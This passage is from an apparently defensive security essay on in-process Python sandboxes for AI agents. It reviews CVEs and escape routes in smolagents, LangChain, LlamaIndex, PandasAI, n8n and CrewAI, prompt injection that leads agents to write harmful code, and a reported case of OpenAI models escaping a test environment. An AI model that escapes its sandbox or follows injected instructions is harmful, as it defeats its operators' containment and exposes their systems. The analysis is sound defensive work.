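| `[120, 80, 45]` | Builds an ordinary Python list | Whether the result is a dangerous object |
| `while invoices:` | Runs the loop three times | Whether the loop has passed 1,000,000 iterations |
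| `invoices.pop` | Looks up the list's `pop` method | Whether the name begins and ends with two underscores |
| `invoices.pop()` | Calls the method | Whether the result is a dangerous object |
| `math.ceil(total * 1.1)` | Multiplies, then calls `ceil` | Whether either result is a dangerous object |
| `print(...)` | Stores the output for the agent | Whether the output exceeds a limit, by default 50,000 characters |

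The executor also limits the whole program, stopping it if it performs too many elementary operations or runs for more than 30 seconds. The developer can change or remove the time limit. This limit can stop a single long calculation that the operation count would miss, but only if the executor can interrupt C code, which pysandbox's timeout could not do.

The executor keeps variables between runs, so the agent's next program can still use `total`. Developers can also add functions for the agent to call, and these become part of *S*, the set of objects the code starts with.

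### Checking results as well as names

An import check alone would let a program read `os` from an allowed module such as `random`. Version 1.10 added a check that, according to Hugging Face, inspects every value an operation returns, regardless of how the program reached it. Numbers, strings and lists pass, but functions such as `exec` and modules such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs, cause an error.

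This check blocks certain objects no matter which link in the object graph leads to them, whereas RestrictedPython's underscore rule blocks the links themselves. If a new version of Python adds an attribute that leads to `os`, somebody has to add its name to a filter on names, but this check already covers `os`. It is still a blocklist, though, so it may omit dangerous objects.

According to the release notes copied in Safety's *Smolagents*, the developers extended the check to all evaluations in version 1.11 and repaired the check for `os.system`, an obvious function to forbid because it runs operating-system commands. They also corrected a typo in their list of dangerous functions. Ribbens had made a similar mistake in 2016, when he misspelled an entry in his own blocklist.

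Version 1.11 also made the executor refuse, by default, every module that the developer hadn't authorised and every attribute whose name begins and ends with two underscores. These *dunder* attributes include many of the links that earlier escapes used.

Two versions later, the maintainers relaxed the rule on modules. They debated whether authorising a large library such as `numpy` should also authorise its many submodules, like `numpy.random`, or whether users should have to name each one. They considered naming each submodule safer but authorising them all at once "much more practical", and chose the more practical option, with a blocklist for dangerous submodules.

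### Real objects and real library code

The evaluator is new, but it works on ordinary CPython objects. The list in the invoice program is a CPython list, `pop` is CPython's own method, and `ceil` is the same C function that any other Python program would call. The executor decides whether to call `ceil` and inspects the number it returns, but has no control over what the function does while it runs.

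That is harmless with `ceil`, but many library functions do more than return a value. Suppose the developer has authorised pandas, a library for working with tables, and the program saves a table to disk. Pandas opens and writes the file in ordinary Python, outside the evaluator. The call then returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which is not a dangerous object.

Williams (2025) tested this in *Autonomous AI Agents*. The executor allows only 11 modules by default, but Williams found an example in Hugging Face's own course on agents that authorised six more, including pandas and numpy, without any warning. More than 100,000 people had signed up for the course. Williams authorised the same six and asked an agent to read the source files of agent programs and to create a new Python file. The agent did both, though not on every attempt.

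An attacker who could steer an agent like this might overwrite the agent's source code. The new code would run without the executor's restrictions the next time somebody started the agent. Williams's agent used only library functions that the developer had allowed, so it didn't have to bypass any checks.

The test also casts doubt on the claim in Hugging Face's guide for version 1.13 that targeted attacks on the executor require a compromised model. Williams needed only a prompt and an ordinary model; the test code was set to use OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini. The guide itself lists prompt injection among the risks of running model-written code.

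Real objects also keep their usual links to classes and module globals. The executor can refuse to follow these links for the program, but it can't remove them.

The trusted computing base therefore includes CPython, every authorised library and the evaluator. The evaluator is not small. Hugging Face's reference for version 1.26.0 lists one of the executor classes at line 1,677 of its source file, while Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, says the library's main agent code is under 1,000 lines.

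### Four advisories

Four CVE entries concern the local executor:

| Published | Number | Version | Kind of flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CVE-2025-5120 | Reported in 1.14.0 | The executor didn't check what some builtins returned | 1.17.0 |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-9959 | Before 1.21.0 | Incomplete checks on dunder attributes | 1.21.0 |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-2654 | 1.24.0 | An authorised module can send requests to any address | None known by June 2026 |
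| March 2026 | CVE-2026-4963 | 1.25.0.dev0 | Incomplete fix of CVE-2025-9959 | None known by June 2026 |

CVE-2025-5120 has the most serious rating of the four. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an attacker could use allowed modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Miggo's analysis of the patch, *CVE 2025 5120*, traces one cause to the builtins that the executor supplied, which included Python's ordinary `getattr`. The executor didn't check what `getattr` returned, so a program could use it to get a forbidden module from inside an allowed one. The developers fixed this by wrapping such functions so that the executor checks their results.

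RestrictedPython's users can make much the same mistake by supplying the ordinary `getattr` as a guard. The smolagents maintainers had already announced that the executor inspected every returned value, which was the right rule, and had extended the check in version 1.11, but they hadn't applied it everywhere.

#### Why CVE-2025-5120 has two scores

OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) scores the flaw 7.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), from Python's own advisory database, scores it 9.9 on the same scale. In both entries, an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without an account and without much difficulty. Both also give the same ratings for damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

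They differ in two assumptions. The 7.6 score is for an attack that requires somebody other than the attacker to take part, perhaps by asking the agent to read a web page containing a prompt injection, and whose damage stays within one security authority. The 9.9 score is for an attack that needs nobody else's participation and crosses from one security authority to another, as code does when it escapes from a sandbox. Under the CVSS formula, changing only the first assumption would raise 7.6 to 8.6, and changing only the second would raise it to 8.8.

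The answer to the first question depends on how people use the agent. If the public can talk to it, an attacker may need no help from a user. The answer to the second depends on whether the executor was ever a security boundary. Neither question is settled. Fluid Attacks' *CVE 2025 5120* lists the assumptions behind the 9.9 score next to an assessment on version 4.0 of the same scale, which assumes some passive involvement by a user and no damage beyond the vulnerable system. On both points, the newer assessment is closer to the 7.6 score.

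The two OSV entries also differ on which versions had the flaw. The entry with the lower score lists only 1.14.0, while the other lists every release before 1.17.0. The longer list is more plausible, because the flaw wasn't fixed until 1.17.0. An administrator who relied on the shorter list could have kept using 1.16 without realising it needed an update.

#### Two attempts to block dunder attributes

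The second advisory, CVE-2025-9959, concerns version 1.11's ban on dunder attributes. The executor did not fully validate these attributes, so a program could still use them to escape. NVD's *CVE-2025-9959 Detail* adds that the attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. JFrog, a software company, assigned the CVE number, and OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.6.

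Version 1.21.0 contained the fix. Hugging Face announced that the executor now blocked dunder calls, but warned that it was "not fully isolated" and that developers should use a remote executor for untrusted code.

CVE-2026-4963 concerns this fix, which NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* describes as incomplete. The entry names three functions in the evaluator, which handle calls, `with` blocks and combined assignments such as `total += 5`. In ordinary Python, all three operations can run an object's dunder methods even if the code never names those methods. That may be why the earlier checks missed something, although NVD doesn't explain the mechanism. The security database VulDB gave the flaw a medium score of 5.3, even though its effect, running injected code, resembles that of the flaw scored 9.9.

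The record lists 1.25.0.dev0, a development version before the 1.25.0 release. Positive Technologies' *Hugging Face · Smolagents · CVE-2026-4963* reported no known fixed version and suggested restricting the three functions until there was a patch. Few developers could follow this advice, because agents in smolagents call their tools as Python functions, and one of the three functions handles those calls.

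The developers banned dunder attributes in version 1.11 and strengthened the ban in version 1.21.0, but researchers still found a gap. RestrictedPython had similar trouble with the many ways of assigning a name.

#### A module that did its job

CVE-2026-2654 is different because no check failed. It arises only if the developer authorises `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages. The executor then lets the program send a request to any address. stack.watch's *Smolagents Huggingface Smolagents* dates the vulnerability to 18 February 2026, about a month after PyPI published version 1.24.0.

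Security researchers call this *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests that the attacker couldn't make directly. If the agent runs inside a company's network, its programs may be able to reach internal services that outsiders can't. On some cloud platforms they could also reach an address that gives out temporary credentials. Miggo calls this a weakness in the design of the sandbox, which doesn't restrict the addresses that programs can contact.

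OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3067* (2026) scores the flaw 6.3 on one version of CVSS and 2.1 on a newer one. Snyk lists no fixed version. A fix would be awkward because some developers want their agents to reach services on their own networks. The executor would need a policy for each host, much like the guards that RestrictedPython's users have to write.

Late in May 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* listed nothing on the local executor more recent than CVE-2026-4963.

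### From "more secure" to "not a security sandbox"

The maintainers never promised complete safety, but they used to be more confident. In early documentation, when the class was still called `LocalPythonInterpreter`, Hugging Face described it as "designed for security" but "not watertight". By version 1.13, the guide called the executor "more secure" and "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be". It also reported that the developers had used the executor for many purposes without seeing any damage. That shows it guarded against accidents in ordinary use, but it is little evidence of how the executor would withstand an attacker.

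The firmest warnings came in 2026. In the README for version 1.25.0, released on 14 May, Roucher wrote that the executor "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". According to the README, the executor's restrictions are "best-effort mitigations only", and developers should not run untrusted code in it.

Hugging Face gave the opposite advice in the reference documentation for the same version, saying that the restrictions on imports and builtins made the executor "suitable for running untrusted code". The maintainers corrected this in the reference for version 1.26.0, which was online by early June. They now write that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommend a remote executor for untrusted code.

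Neither document gives a reason for the change. The README's warning came seven weeks after CVE-2026-4963 was published, so the reports may have prompted it, but the maintainers had been recommending remote execution since at least version 1.13. The new wording is closer to that advice than the old reference was. Roucher refers readers to a separate security policy for instructions on reporting vulnerabilities.

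Outside databases have been slower to change. Python's advisory database published its entry for CVE-2025-5120 on 29 June 2026, more than six weeks after the new README, but the entry still describes the executor as a "core security boundary intended to isolate untrusted code". NVD's 2025 record uses the same words.

### A flaw or documented behaviour?

Whether the two 2026 reports describe vulnerabilities depends partly on what the executor was supposed to do. The maintainers had warned for over a year that local execution was not fully safe, and had offered isolated alternatives. Someone defending them could argue that a program that gets past the restrictions only confirms this warning and should not be reported as a vulnerability.

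This defence is strongest for CVE-2026-2654. The executor allowed a module that the developer had authorised, and the module sent requests, as designed. Williams had written seven months earlier that the risk of adding `requests` should be obvious. The danger from a cloud platform's credentials is less obvious, and a clearer warning would help developers, but the executor didn't break any rule it was said to enforce.

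CVE-2026-4963 is harder to excuse. The maintainers had announced that the executor blocked dunder calls, and the report describes a gap in that fix. An executor that doesn't enforce its own rules is faulty, even if it is meant only as a guard rail. The reference for 1.25.0 strengthens the case for calling the gap a security flaw, because it still recommended the executor for untrusted code nearly two months after NVD published the report. A developer who followed that advice would have had good reason to expect a security boundary.

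The *huggingface / smolagents* page on huntr, a website that pays researchers for finding security flaws, lists 23 reports. Only CVE-2025-5120 earned a payment, of $250. Another report, which described escapes from the executor in version 1.13.0, is listed as critical but was closed as "informative" and earned nothing. The page doesn't explain why one escape earned a reward and the other did not.

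According to NVD, the maintainers didn't respond to early contact about CVE-2026-4963, and GitLab's list has the same statement for CVE-2026-2654. In December 2025 they had quickly dealt with a report about a different component, the remote executor. Zero Day Initiative (2025), a programme that buys and publishes vulnerability research, submitted that report to a bug-bounty programme, which rejected it the next day as out of scope. The maintainers then closed the case as a duplicate.

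The documents have agreed since version 1.26.0, so the maintainers can more fairly treat another escape as a known limitation. But a warning only helps developers who read it and choose a different executor. The README's quick demonstration creates an agent with a web-search tool and doesn't select a sandbox. In version 1.13, an agent set up that way would have run its code in the local executor, even though any page it read could contain a prompt injection.

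## Checking generated code before running it: other agent frameworks

Hugging Face wrote its own evaluator for smolagents, which is a lot of work. Several other agent frameworks inspect the model's program once and then hand it to Python's ordinary `exec`. At the invoice company, the method would go like this:

1. The framework parses the program into a syntax tree, or simply searches its text.
2. It looks for import statements and forbidden names, such as `eval`.
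3. If it finds one, it refuses to run the program.
4. Otherwise it calls `exec`, with a table of builtins that leaves out `open` and other dangerous functions.

This kind of check is easy to write, and the program runs at full speed. But the framework runs the model's code unchanged and makes no further checks once `exec` has started. RestrictedPython, by contrast, adds guards to the program that examine values while it runs.

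### Names in the tree and values at run time

A syntax tree shows which names a program uses, but not always which objects those names will refer to. Suppose a script picks a function for each invoice from a table called `steps`:

```python
step = steps[invoice["type"]]
step(invoice)
```

The invoice determines which function runs, and it may arrive after the check. The syntax tree is the same whether `step` is a function that adds tax or one that deletes files.

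Even with all the data known in advance, no checker can always predict whether a program will open a file. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. If a program calls `open` after a long calculation, the call happens only if the calculation finishes.

A checker can avoid having to predict this by refusing any program that it can't show to be harmless, but in ordinary Python that would rule out most useful programs. The frameworks therefore accept code that they haven't shown to be safe and refuse only what their developers thought to forbid.

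### LangChain's growing list of names

LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, includes a component called PALChain that solves word problems by having the model write a function named `solution`, then running it and printing the answer. Wiz's *CVE-2023-36258* reports that LangChain versions up to 0.0.235 passed the model's code to `exec` without proper validation. An attacker who could influence the question could get the model to write code that ran operating-system commands.

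LangChain's developers responded by checking the code's syntax tree for forbidden imports and functions. The check blocked import statements but not `__import__`, the builtin function that carries them out, and NVD's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) reports that attackers could use that function to get around the check. The developers fixed this in version 0.0.306.

That wasn't enough either, because OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) lists eight attribute names that still got past the check, including those that link a function to its globals and a class to its subclasses. The entry dates from June 2026, but the flaw is older. The developers fixed it in version 0.0.52 of the separate package that now contains PALChain. LangChain's published source code forbids the eight attributes in the advisory and `__code__`. A list that follows the reports this closely protects against the reported attacks but gives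 little reason to expect it to stop new ones.

The check also has a narrower purpose than its users might assume. Its two lists contain names associated with running commands but omit `open`, so even a perfect version of the check would not protect the host's files.

LangChain's maintainers admitted the weakness six weeks before NVD published the `__import__` flaw. On 29 August 2023, Gruevski (2023) wrote in *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains* that the library's mitigations were "no replacement for proper sandboxing". He explained that this had to take place outside the Python process, so developers who used PALChain would have to arrange it themselves. PALChain now raises an error unless the developer sets an option called `allow_dangerous_code`. The option doesn't restrict the code, but it makes PALChain harder to use without knowing the risk.

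### LlamaIndex and PandasAI

LlamaIndex, which connects language models to collections of data, had functions called `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`. In April 2024, GitLab's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024) reported that an attacker could use prompt injection to get past the restrictions in `safe_eval` and run arbitrary code. The attack got around the fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-39662. The person who reported the new flaw demonstrated it by creating a file on the system.

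Four months later, the security company HiddenLayer published *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), which reported another route to arbitrary code execution. The report describes a function that checked the source code, along with an import allowlist and a restricted table of globals. It covers version 0.10.29 and newer, in the `llama-index-experimental` package. GitLab had filed the April flaw under LlamaIndex's core package. Users of the later package had a warning in its name, although the functions were still called "safe".

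The allowlist included the large libraries pandas, numpy, scipy and matplotlib. As Williams later showed with smolagents, an import allowlist that includes pandas can't protect files, even if the checker inspects the syntax tree more carefully.

PandasAI lets people ask questions about their data in plain language. It turns each question into Python or SQL code and runs it. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) covers versions up to 2.4.3. Researchers at NVIDIA showed that certain prompts could get past PandasAI's import restrictions, allowlists and protections against manipulating the model. The resulting code then ran with all the permissions of the process running PandasAI.

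The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws, blames the PandasAI flaw on the difficulty of keeping code and data apart in AI agents. That explains how an attacker gets a model to write harmful code, but how much the code could do once it was running depended on where PandasAI ran it. PandasAI's developers responded to both problems by adding a choice of three security levels, one of which turns the protections off, and releasing a separate sandbox.

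### n8n replaces one sandbox with another

n8n is a platform for automating business tasks. Its users can add steps of their own Python through a feature called the Code node, so here the untrusted code may come from a person as well as a model. Older versions ran the code in Pyodide, a build of CPython for WebAssembly, the binary format that web browsers can run. NVD's *CVE-2025-68668*, published in December 2025, describes how a user with permission to edit workflows could escape and run commands on the host with n8n's own privileges. This affected versions from 1.0.0 until 2.0.0.

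n8n replaced Pyodide, which doesn't screen code, with a *task runner* that does. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, n8n's developers introduced the task runner as an option in version 1.111.0, calling it more secure isolation, and made it the default in 2.0.0.

*Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, January 2026) showed how to escape from the task runner too. By default, the runner forbade all imports and 22 builtins, including `open`, `getattr` and `type`. It checked every node in the syntax tree and then ran the code with `exec`.

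In the escape, Nehorai used a format string to print the sandbox's own security settings as text. A Python attribute error holds a reference to the object involved, so combining string formatting with such an error gave the code live objects, and through them the host's modules. n8n fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0863, in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

Nehorai presents this as an example of how changes to a language undermine syntax-tree sandboxes. The link from exceptions was such a change, added in Python 3.10, but string formatting was already an old problem. n8n's developers could have found both features in RestrictedPython's advisories.

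The same difficulty arises in JavaScript. Nehorai also escaped n8n's sandbox for JavaScript expressions, which blocked a dangerous property if the code reached it through an object. JavaScript's old `with` statement can make a plain variable name refer to an object's property. The checker treated the name as a harmless variable, but it referred to the blocked property when the code ran.

#### A separate process with the same permissions

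How much an attacker gained from the Python flaw depended on how an administrator set up the runner. In *internal mode*, n8n starts the runner as a second process on the same machine, under the same user account. In *external mode*, the runner has its own container.

Internal mode separates the memory of the two processes, so code in the runner can't simply follow a traceback to n8n's objects. But if the code gets past the screening, the operating system lets it do whatever n8n may do, such as read stored credentials. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this arrangement "insecure by design". n8n's developers have deprecated internal mode from version 3.0 and plan to remove it. They recommend external mode for production use and for any system that holds sensitive data.

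External mode reduces the damage from an escape but does not prevent one. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494* describes a February 2026 flaw in which the runner did not sufficiently restrict some built-in objects. It warns that even in external mode, code in the container might reach or affect other tasks on the same runner. If several customers share a runner, one customer's code may put another's data at risk.

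The databases contain at least six entries for escapes from the replacement runner or its checks in the first half of 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026), from June, reports that the syntax-tree validator failed and that a user could reach the names in the runner's own module. A week later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) reported another escape, which n8n fixed in versions 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4. Administrators would have had to keep up with a series of urgent updates whether they relied on the screening or used external mode, but those who used external mode had a container in place in the meantime.

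### When the container is missing

CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, had a Code Interpreter tool that normally ran model-written Python in a Docker container. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it used SandboxPython, an in-language sandbox, instead. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) treats this as two vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-2275 and CVE-2026-2287.

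CVE-2026-2275 arose because SandboxPython's blocklist of modules omitted `ctypes`, which lets Python code call C functions directly and so get around restrictions on Python objects. Google's App Engine had withheld the same module 15 years earlier.

CVE-2026-2287 concerns the fallback itself, which would have been a fault even if SandboxPython had no known gaps. A developer might test an agent with Docker running and conclude that it could safely read web pages. If Docker later stopped for some ordinary reason, the agent would keep working with a much weaker barrier, without anyone having chosen the change. An attacker who could make Docker fail could trigger the fallback deliberately.

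CrewAI replied that its public documentation described the fallback and that the tool checked for Docker at the start of every execution. Neither point resolves the objection, because a developer who has read the documentation still needs to know when the fallback happens, and checking more often doesn't help if the tool runs the code without a container anyway. CrewAI did acknowledge that the fallback was silent and that users might expect Docker isolation throughout.

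The alternative is to *fail closed*, which means not running the code when the intended barrier is missing. But an agent that fails closed stops working whenever Docker does, and someone trying the framework on a laptop without Docker can't run code at all. A framework could let that person explicitly choose the weaker sandbox without making it the default for everyone.

CrewAI's developers first planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the blocklist, show clearer warnings and consider an option to fail closed. By 20 May 2026 they had removed the whole tool, including the Docker version. They now tell users to run code in external sandboxes, such as those from E2B and Daytona.

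### How the developers responded

| Framework | Method | Year | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain's PALChain | Plain `exec`, then a blocklist applied to the syntax tree | From 2023 | No proper validation, then missing names | Patched the filter, changed the documentation and required an opt-in |
| LlamaIndex's `safe_eval` | Source check, import allowlist and restricted globals | 2023–2024 | Restrictions that code could bypass | Patched the filter after the 2023 report |
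| PandasAI | Import restrictions and allowlists | 2025 | Prompts that produced code the restrictions didn't stop | Added security levels and a separate sandbox |
| n8n's first Python node | Pyodide | 2025 | Commands could reach the host | Moved execution to a task runner |
| n8n's task runner | Syntax-tree check and reduced builtins | 2026 | Formatting with exceptions, and insufficiently restricted objects | Patched the filter and deprecated internal mode |
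| CrewAI's Code Interpreter | Docker, with a module blocklist as the fallback | 2026 | `ctypes`, and a silent change of barrier | Removed the feature |

Patching the filter was the most common response, and CrewAI had planned to do the same. A patch is usually the quickest way to stop a known attack without breaking users' programs. But researchers got past the patched filters in LangChain and LlamaIndex, and found more escapes from n8n's runner after its January fix.

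The developers of LangChain, n8n and CrewAI all eventually told users to rely on isolation outside the process, though their products differed. LangChain's component was experimental, n8n's was part of a commercial product, and CrewAI's already used containers most of the time. Their agreement is better evidence against relying on screening than the number of advisories is.

### Reports, scores and harm

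Advisory counts measure how often people reported flaws, not how often a method fails. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) and OSV's *CVE-2023-36095* (2023) both describe PALChain's use of `exec`, and OSV's *GHSA-57fc-8q82-gfp3* (2023) appears to describe it again, so a count of entries might include one mistake three times. Nobody has published the number of programs that each framework ran safely, so there is no failure rate to compare. n8n's long list may also partly reflect researchers' attention after the January report, and a framework may have no advisories because no one looked for flaws.

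The severity scores, like those for smolagents, depend on assumptions about how people use the software. OSV gives PALChain's missing attribute names 9.8 out of 10, assuming that an attacker can reach the application over a network without an account. A student who runs PALChain on a laptop to solve homework problems faces much less risk. GitLab's copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-25115, one of n8n's 2026 escapes, recommends a lower rating if the runner is in external mode. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives CrewAI's flaw 9.6, although the attack works only when the tool can't reach Docker.

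There is little public evidence of harm. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, records whether it knows of attacks that use a flaw, or only of a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that an attack works. It recorded neither for PandasAI's flaw (Exploit Intel, *CVE-2024-12366*) or n8n's Pyodide flaw (MITRE, *CVE-2025-68668*). It recorded a proof of concept but no attacks for LlamaIndex's `safe_eval`, the January escape from n8n's runner and CrewAI's fallback.

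These assessments can quickly go out of date. CISA assessed the Pyodide flaw on the day NVD published it, before most attackers would have had time to use it. A company whose agent leaked a password might also never discover how it happened, or might have no reason to tell anyone.

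## What a restricted local executor can be relied on for

Whether a local executor is good enough depends on who might influence the code and what an attacker would encounter after getting past the executor. A developer can't judge this from the shortage of known attacks. Microsoft uses a similar test to decide which reported flaws in Windows need a security update. It defines a security boundary as a separation between "security domains with different levels of trust", such as the barrier between two processes or the one around a virtual machine. Microsoft intends to fix serious flaws in these boundaries.

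Microsoft puts *defence-in-depth* features, such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses, in a separate category. These features make attacks harder but may have limits by design. Microsoft doesn't normally issue an update when someone bypasses one, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a boundary or some other way in, such as tricking a user.

When an agent runs directly on a laptop, its local executor is a guard rail rather than a security boundary. Hugging Face says it isn't a security sandbox, and nothing behind it would stop an attacker, since code that escapes has all the permissions of the person who started the agent. The executor's usefulness therefore depends on where the harmful code comes from.

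### The four sources of harmful code

A local executor is most useful against ordinary model errors, the first risk listed in Hugging Face's guide. If the invoice agent tries to clean up temporary files with `os`, the executor blocks the import. It also stops accidental infinite loops.

The executor doesn't stop mistakes made with modules and tools the developer has allowed. If the agent has pandas and saves a table under the name of an existing file, it overwrites that file. If it passes the wrong list to a tool that emails customers, the emails still go out.

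Models are also "really good at iterating against error messages", as Willison writes in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*. This helps when the error comes from a missing feature, because the model rewrites its code without it. But a model that has misinterpreted its task may respond to a ban on `open` by writing the same file with pandas, getting around the guard rail without anyone planning an attack.

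A compromised model is much harder to stop. smolagents is open source, so someone who tampers with a model can test an escape on their own copy of the executor and then train the model to produce it. The executor would stop only an attacker who hadn't tested the escape. Hugging Face's low estimate of this risk is a good reason to choose a well-known model, but it offers little reassurance about one downloaded from an unknown account.

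With prompt injection, the attacker controls some of the text that the model reads but not the model itself. The model may ignore the attacker's instructions, and even Williams's direct prompts didn't work every time. If the model obeys, the executor stops crude requests, such as running a system command. But an attacker can prepare for a known executor here too, and doesn't need an escape if the developer has authorised a library that already does what the attacker wants. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* calls filtering insufficient for agents because attackers can write prompts that evade the filters or misuse trusted library functions. For an agent that reads web pages, a local executor reduces the number of attacks that work, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a password.

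Hostile users of a public agent are in the best position to attack it. They write prompts directly and see the replies, so they can learn from each failure and try again. Suppose an escape exists, and a certain prompt has a 2 per cent chance of getting the model to write it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Repetition achieves nothing if the executor has no gap, but a developer can't assume that, so a public agent needs a security boundary.

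### Does the older record carry over to agents?

People attacked rexec and pysandbox by writing Python themselves, whereas an agent's attacker usually has to go through a model. The smolagents evaluator also works differently from both. So one could reasonably doubt that the older failures say much about agents. They are relevant if agents share the conditions that made those failures possible and costly:

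1. The executor runs in the same process as the host program.
2. The host gives the code some of its own objects.
3. Whoever shapes the code can try repeatedly.

If the first condition holds, one escape exposes everything in the process. If the second holds, the code receives objects that already link to the rest of the host. If the third holds, even a gap that is hard to find or exploit can be dangerous.

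Any restricted local executor meets the first condition by definition. Smolagents meets the second because its tools are ordinary Python objects in the host's process. Tools often need access to something valuable, such as a database connection, to be useful. Whether the third condition holds depends on where the code comes from. Users of a public agent can repeat an attack, and so can someone who plants instructions on many web pages, but a model's occasional accidental errors aren't attempts to find a gap in the restrictions.

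The older record therefore applies to prompt injection, hostile users, and a compromised model whose author has tested an escape beforehand. It is much weaker evidence about honest mistakes, for which rexec may have worked well enough, and it doesn't give the probability that any particular executor will fail.

#### "The interpreter checks every step"

The most serious objection is that the smolagents evaluator controls each step of the model's program, which neither rexec nor pysandbox could do.

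The evaluator controls only the model's own program. It still works on real CPython objects, with all their references to other objects, and calls library code that it can't control.

Monty, Pydantic's interpreter, avoids this problem. It is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and it uses its own objects instead of CPython's. A number in Monty has no link leading to the host's classes, and the program can affect the host only through functions the host supplies. Monty runs in the host's process, so the first condition still holds, but the second mostly doesn't.

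The objection therefore holds for Monty's design but not for the one in smolagents. The tradeoff is a much smaller language, which didn't even let programs define classes when Willison tried it. Monty's developers also have to get the interpreter right, since a memory error in it could expose the whole process. Monty is too new for an absence of escapes to be much evidence that it's secure, but the failures of rexec and pysandbox aren't good evidence against it.

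#### "Well-known models aren't hostile"

This is probably true, and it removes most of the worry about a compromised model. It doesn't help with the other attacks, in which somebody uses an uncompromised model to write harmful code, as Williams did. Models can also find flaws themselves. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* reports that in 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in its network proxy.

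#### "Patches will eventually close the gaps"

Two people submitted separate reports of escapes from the smolagents executor on 30 July 2025, and huntr marks both as duplicates. When people who search separately keep finding the same flaws, there may not be many easy ones left. But they may also have looked in the same obvious places.

The later record is less encouraging. Snyk lists a flaw that affects every version from 1.21.0 onwards, the version meant to fix the previous escape. The executor also has to keep up with new Python features and with libraries that developers authorise but the maintainers have never reviewed. Patches are more likely to eventually close every escape in a small, fixed language that works only on its own objects.

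Patches also take time. huntr lists the project's response times as 43 days to a first reply and 97 days to a fix. If the executor is the only barrier, an attacker who knows about a flaw could have about three months to exploit it.

#### "A useful layer doesn't have to be perfect"

This objection is correct if there is another layer. When the whole agent runs in a container, code that escapes the executor is still in the container, and the attacker needs a second flaw, in unrelated software, to reach the rest of the machine. The executor then works like one of Microsoft's defence-in-depth features. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* similarly says that operating system restrictions should make command blocklists redundant, but that blocklists may help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

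The developer has to make sure that the second layer is running, which CrewAI's silent fallback made difficult. A layer that catches most attacks can also do harm if someone trusts it enough to connect the agent to sensitive data without any other protection.

Williams recommends the local executor for development and Docker or a remote service for production. This is sensible for an agent that handles only test data, but a developer's laptop isn't necessarily safe. NVIDIA points out that such machines often hold many passwords, access tokens and private source files. An agent that reads strangers' web pages can encounter a prompt injection even in early testing.

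The local executor is a reasonable choice on its own if all the agent's instructions and data come from people the developer trusts and a mistake would be easy to undo. Williams also advises keeping the default imports. If the agent needs a database or a website, the developer should write a specific tool with its own limits rather than authorise a general library. At the invoice company, that could be a read-only function that looks up one invoice by number.

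### Four ways to enforce limits from outside

According to NVIDIA's guidance, checks inside an agent's software are not enough because the software can inspect a command before it starts, but can't control what happens once that command starts another program. Restrictions in the operating system cover the new program too, however it started.

The main kinds of external isolation differ in what enforces the limits:

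| Method | What enforces the limits | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A process with a system-call filter | The host's kernel | The kernel, the filter's rules and any files or connections left open for the process |
| A container | The host's kernel, which gives the code its own view of files and processes | The kernel, the container software and its settings |
| A virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor, with help from the processor | The monitor, the processor and any connection to the host |
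| Python compiled to WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime | The runtime and the functions that the host supplies |

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project that TechRadar describes, rates the strength of a limit from 0 to 4. A limit that the confined process can ignore scores 1. A limit enforced by ordinary software scores 2 if the process can't get around it from inside. A permanent restriction in the kernel scores 3. A limit scores 4 if it works because the protected thing isn't there. For example, a virtual machine can protect the host's files because its own disk doesn't contain them. A local executor with known gaps would be unlikely to score 2.

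#### Processes and containers

The second calculator at the start used a system-call filter. The developer of such a filter must decide which system calls Python needs, and carelessly allowing one can make the other restrictions useless.

A container also gives the code its own files and process list, but it shares the host's kernel. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents securely, one kernel vulnerability is enough for the code to escape. Microsoft says Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, aren't intended to separate customers who may attack one another. It recommends containers that run inside virtual machines for that.

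A container's settings matter as much as the kernel. Researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tests in which an AI agent tries to get out of a container. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that every successful escape used a published vulnerability or a known mistake in the container's settings. In some tests, the container could write to the host's folders or send commands to Docker. A developer who allows either for convenience removes much of the container's protection.

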